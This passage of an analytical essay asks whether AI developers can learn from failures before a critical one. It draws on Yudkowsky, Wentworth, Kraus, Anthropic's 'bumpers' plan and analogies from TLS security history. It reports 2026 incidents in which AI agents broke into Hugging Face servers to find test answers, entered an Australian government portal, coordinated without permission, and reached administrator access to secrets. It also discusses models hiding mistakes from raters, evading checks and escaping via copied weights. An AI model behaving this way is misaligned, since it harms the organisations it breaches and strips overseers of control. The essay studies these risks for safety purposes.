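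Many people reply that developers will get lots of tries because they will build weaker systems first. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that a project is survivable because many of its parts are. His example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building on its borders in 1929 after learning from the First World War. French soldiers had many chances to fight German soldiers, and France could lose some of those fights without losing the war. But in 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders had expected to delay an invasion for days, and France could not extend the line and fight the same invasion again.

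He also explains why safe experiments could mislead. You can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing. Similarly, a weaker AI system that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't overpower anyone. He writes that the experiment differs from the situation that matters, "not least because it is safe".

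These examples support the claim that careful people often fail at something new, but they don't show that a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. People survived all three failures and learned from them, as Yudkowsky acknowledges about Mars Observer. The rest of his argument relies on the view that anything vastly more intelligent than humanity is lethally dangerous if something goes badly enough wrong.

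### Problems that training can hide

Even a gradual failure can go unrepaired. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that people will probably survive if this process works for AI, so alignment researchers should focus on the cases where it doesn't.

Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon stop reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better while customers have the same problems. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, has a similar effect. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This corrects the mistakes that people notice but also favours the ones they miss.

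The first patch for padding oracles also hid a symptom, but it was meant to hide information from attackers, and researchers could still study the software. A model that learns to hide its mistakes hides them from the people who are supposed to fix them.

In other cases, people may not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a future model to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could also be used as a bomb. A second AI system could warn people, but they might not know enough to tell a correct warning from a false one.

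Harm can also take a long time to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would not have revealed the damage that decades of use did to people's health. TLS may have had a hidden failure of this kind, if a government was breaking encryption that relied on the shared 1024-bit primes.

Wentworth considers the objection that companies already reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He answers that it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. His argument therefore depends on AI becoming much more destructive than a badly run company, as well as difficult to inspect.

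### Two incidents in 2026

Two failures at OpenAI give some evidence about how repair works for AI systems today. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents were looking for answers to their test. In June, an agent entered an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

OpenAI had asked this agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

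| | Hugging Face | Australian portal (local dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

Both failures led to changes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot". The company locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused some training and introduced stricter monitoring. The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. Optimists expect this cycle of failure and repair, but the dates in the table are less encouraging because people often found out late.

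The history of TLS suggested several conditions that make repair possible, and the two incidents show how far AI systems meet them.

### Seeing the failure

The Hugging Face attack was in one respect easier to study than many attacks on TLS, because the agents wrote out their reasoning in ordinary language and OpenAI had automated monitors that could read it. OpenAI later tested its current monitoring system on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

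But OpenAI had not been running these monitors on the evaluations, and its staff missed other signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff let the evaluation continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed.

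Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own alarm led to an investigation. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June.

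The Australian breach went unnoticed for longer. OpenAI found it almost two months later, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The government's own systems had not detected it. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported that the agent might also have affected three other agencies, though nobody had confirmed this.

More capable systems could be harder to observe. The agents in July left readable plans, so the incident provides little evidence about systems that keep their plans out of their written reasoning. It does show that people can miss a failure even when the evidence is in plain language.

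### Getting a repair to the system

AI companies currently have a better way to deliver updates than the designers of TLS did, and OpenAI could stop the tests and withdraw the model without waiting for anyone else to act.

However, the agents also reached some of the systems that OpenAI needed for its response. On 19 July, they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. OpenAI still stopped them, but a more capable system that wanted to keep running might use such access to disable the monitoring first. An AI system could deliberately do what Viking's engineers did by accident and break its own update channel.

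Developers also lose the channel if a copy of the weights leaves their control. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Adler warns that a misaligned superintelligence could escape its developers' computers and spread across the internet like a virus. Nobody could then stop it by switching it off in one place. Developers who publish their models' weights already face a milder version of this problem. They can release a safer version but can't make anyone delete the old one, much as the IETF could deprecate SSL 2.0 but not remove it from servers.

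### Something to fall back on

When one cipher failed, server operators could usually switch to another. People can also still do without any particular AI model. When OpenAI withdrew the model that led the July attack, its customers lost nothing because the company had never released it.

A substitute is less useful if it has the same fault. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part in the attack. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Models that different companies train in similar ways may have similar failures, just as thousands of servers were vulnerable to the same attack because they used the same prime.

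Falling back will also become harder as people rely on AI for more of their work. Website operators kept TLS 1.0 running for years because switching it off would have cut off a few customers. A company whose AI systems wrote its software, ran its servers and did its safety research would have a much stronger reason to keep those systems running after a warning.

### Limits on the damage

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent in Australia had accessed patient records. Human criminals have done far more damage in that country. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier breaches, including one in 2022 that exposed the personal data of about 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank.

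The damage was small partly because the agents had limited aims. They were looking for answers to a test at Hugging Face and figures on medical spending in Australia. The losses at DigiNotar also depended largely on what the attacker chose to do with the forged certificates. A system with more harmful aims could have done more damage with the same access.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily defeat humanity. Inventing new weapons might take it a long time. Biology laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI models could watch more capable ones for signs of malice. The superintelligence might also face billions of people and billions of other AI agents that wanted to stop it.

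Yudkowsky replies that several superintelligences could reach an agreement that left people out. Kraus thinks alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky believes, and that it might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

The Hugging Face attack gives each of them some support. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks, yet many communicated without permission, shared discoveries and divided up the work. Flaws in separate TLS products could never cooperate like this. But some agents refused to join, others argued against particular tactics, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data, though their resistance did not prevent the attack.

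### Time to act

OpenAI had two months between the agents' first unauthorised message, on 12 May, and the attack on Hugging Face. It wasted most of that time, as the IETF and server operators often did after warnings about TLS. Once the attack began, the agents spread from one machine to several groups of servers in about a day.

The response in Australia was slow at almost every step. After documenting the breach, OpenAI waited about a month to report it, and then wrote to an email address for tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, first looked at the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability after five days. The prime minister's office heard about it after nine days.

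These delays did little harm because the agent was not still inside the portal doing damage. If it had been, a response that took weeks would have been far too slow. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It wants the most serious alerts to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

Adler points out that a plan to detect misalignment early and switch the system off has to work the first time it matters. This moves the critical first try from the AI system to the shutdown mechanism. He is torn about this argument. He thinks such mechanisms should be able to add some safety, but he would not want to bet on them when the stakes are so high. Companies can rehearse a shutdown many times with weaker systems, but they can't be sure that a stronger one would let the same procedure work.

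### If capability rises gradually

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it.

Kraus replies that they don't explain why the break should be so sharp. If capability rises in small steps, developers can use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. The 2026 incidents partly fit this picture, since the agents were capable enough to alarm people but nowhere near capable enough to take over the world.

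Yudkowsky answers that gradual change can still come too fast to learn from. In his analogy, the German army crossed the French border one battalion at a time, but France could not rebuild its defences between battalions. Small steps help only if developers have time to learn from each one and the lessons still apply at the next.

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, takes a less absolute view in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He expects some risk of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and thinks work on weaker systems can substantially reduce the overall risk. He says he and Yudkowsky disagree about how useful this work will be, and that the essay doesn't settle the question.

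In another comment, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, calls a try "critical" if people can't accept its failure, and "first" to the extent that it differs in important ways from earlier ones. He expects several first critical tries, because each generation of AI systems will help build the next. If there were two independent ones, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 56%.

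The same arithmetic shows how much depends on the trend. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI developers go through 20 independent failures, each with a chance p of being unrecoverable. If p stays the same:

chance of surviving all 20 = (1 − p)^20

| Chance that each failure is unrecoverable | Chance of surviving all 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% every time | About 82% |
| 5% every time | About 36% |
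| 5% the first time, then half as much each time | About 90% |
| 1% the first time, then one percentage point more each time | About 10% |

In the third row, developers learn faster than the danger from AI systems grows, and in the fourth they learn more slowly. None of these percentages comes from data.

Surviving many failures would also be weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if each failure carried a 5% risk, people would survive all 20 more than a third of the time. The TLS record is even weaker evidence, because there was practically no chance that a stolen cookie would leave nobody able to repair the protocol. Even hundreds of TLS failures could not have shown which row applies to AI.

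Kokotajlo suggests two ways to improve the odds. Developers can make a critical try less of a first try by testing systems in conditions very close to real use, without revealing that it is a test. They can also make the try less critical by adding monitoring and other safeguards, so that people can survive a failure. Browser makers had a similar safeguard when they tried out drafts of TLS 1.3, because they could switch the new version off if connections failed.

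### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to keep mistakes correctable without first solving alignment. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

Developers would train a model with existing methods and check it for misalignment in several largely independent ways, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a check revealed a problem, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release.

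The essay argues that half a dozen good checks should catch any dangerously misaligned system with roughly the abilities of a human expert. To get past all of them, it would have to hide its intentions in both its written reasoning and its internal workings, and distinguish real opportunities from tests.

How much protection the checks give depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each of six checks misses a dangerous model one time in five. If the misses are independent, all six will miss the same model about once in 15,600 cases. But if one dangerous model in 20 has a feature that defeats every check, all six will miss at least one in 20. Protections in TLS sometimes failed together too, as the key exchange and the Finished check did in Logjam.

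Checks become less reliable with repeated use, because retraining a model until it passes may select one that is good at evading them. If every retrained version is still dangerous and has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in ten attempts is almost 10%. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, which is close to Wentworth's objection to RLHF. The essay suggests that developers with excellent and varied checks might repeat the process thousands of times, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

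Anthropic also recommends asking researchers to deliberately build a misaligned model that can get past the checks, much as the TLS working group invited people to break its drafts. If the researchers succeed, developers learn which checks to improve, but their failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many ways they didn't try.

The Hugging Face attack supports the essay's claim that existing methods can detect dangerous behaviour, since OpenAI's monitors would have caught it. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around the model in the public version of ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, but the company had not used these protections in the evaluation. Similarly, the makers of the servers vulnerable to ROBOT had been given the right instructions years earlier. A plan that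 relies on many layers of protection also relies on companies to use every layer, including in internal tests.

Anthropic acknowledges that systems well beyond human ability might find ways around the plan's checks that no human tester would think of. It hopes that by then, earlier AI systems will be doing much of the safety research. This could greatly speed up the work, but only if those systems are trustworthy, so developers would face a critical try before they had a superintelligence.

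Developers must also be willing to stop. The essay says they should change course if their models keep failing the checks, but accepts that this requires enough time and suitable competitive and regulatory conditions. Kokotajlo is doubtful. He reports that in several simulations at the AI Futures Project, AI systems told company leaders that they could not reliably align the next generation and asked for a pause or a slower pace. The leaders refused because they feared losing to competitors.

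A simulation is a poor guide to what real executives would do. OpenAI did pause some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. But in June, when the warning was an alert about suspicious activity, its staff had let the evaluation continue.
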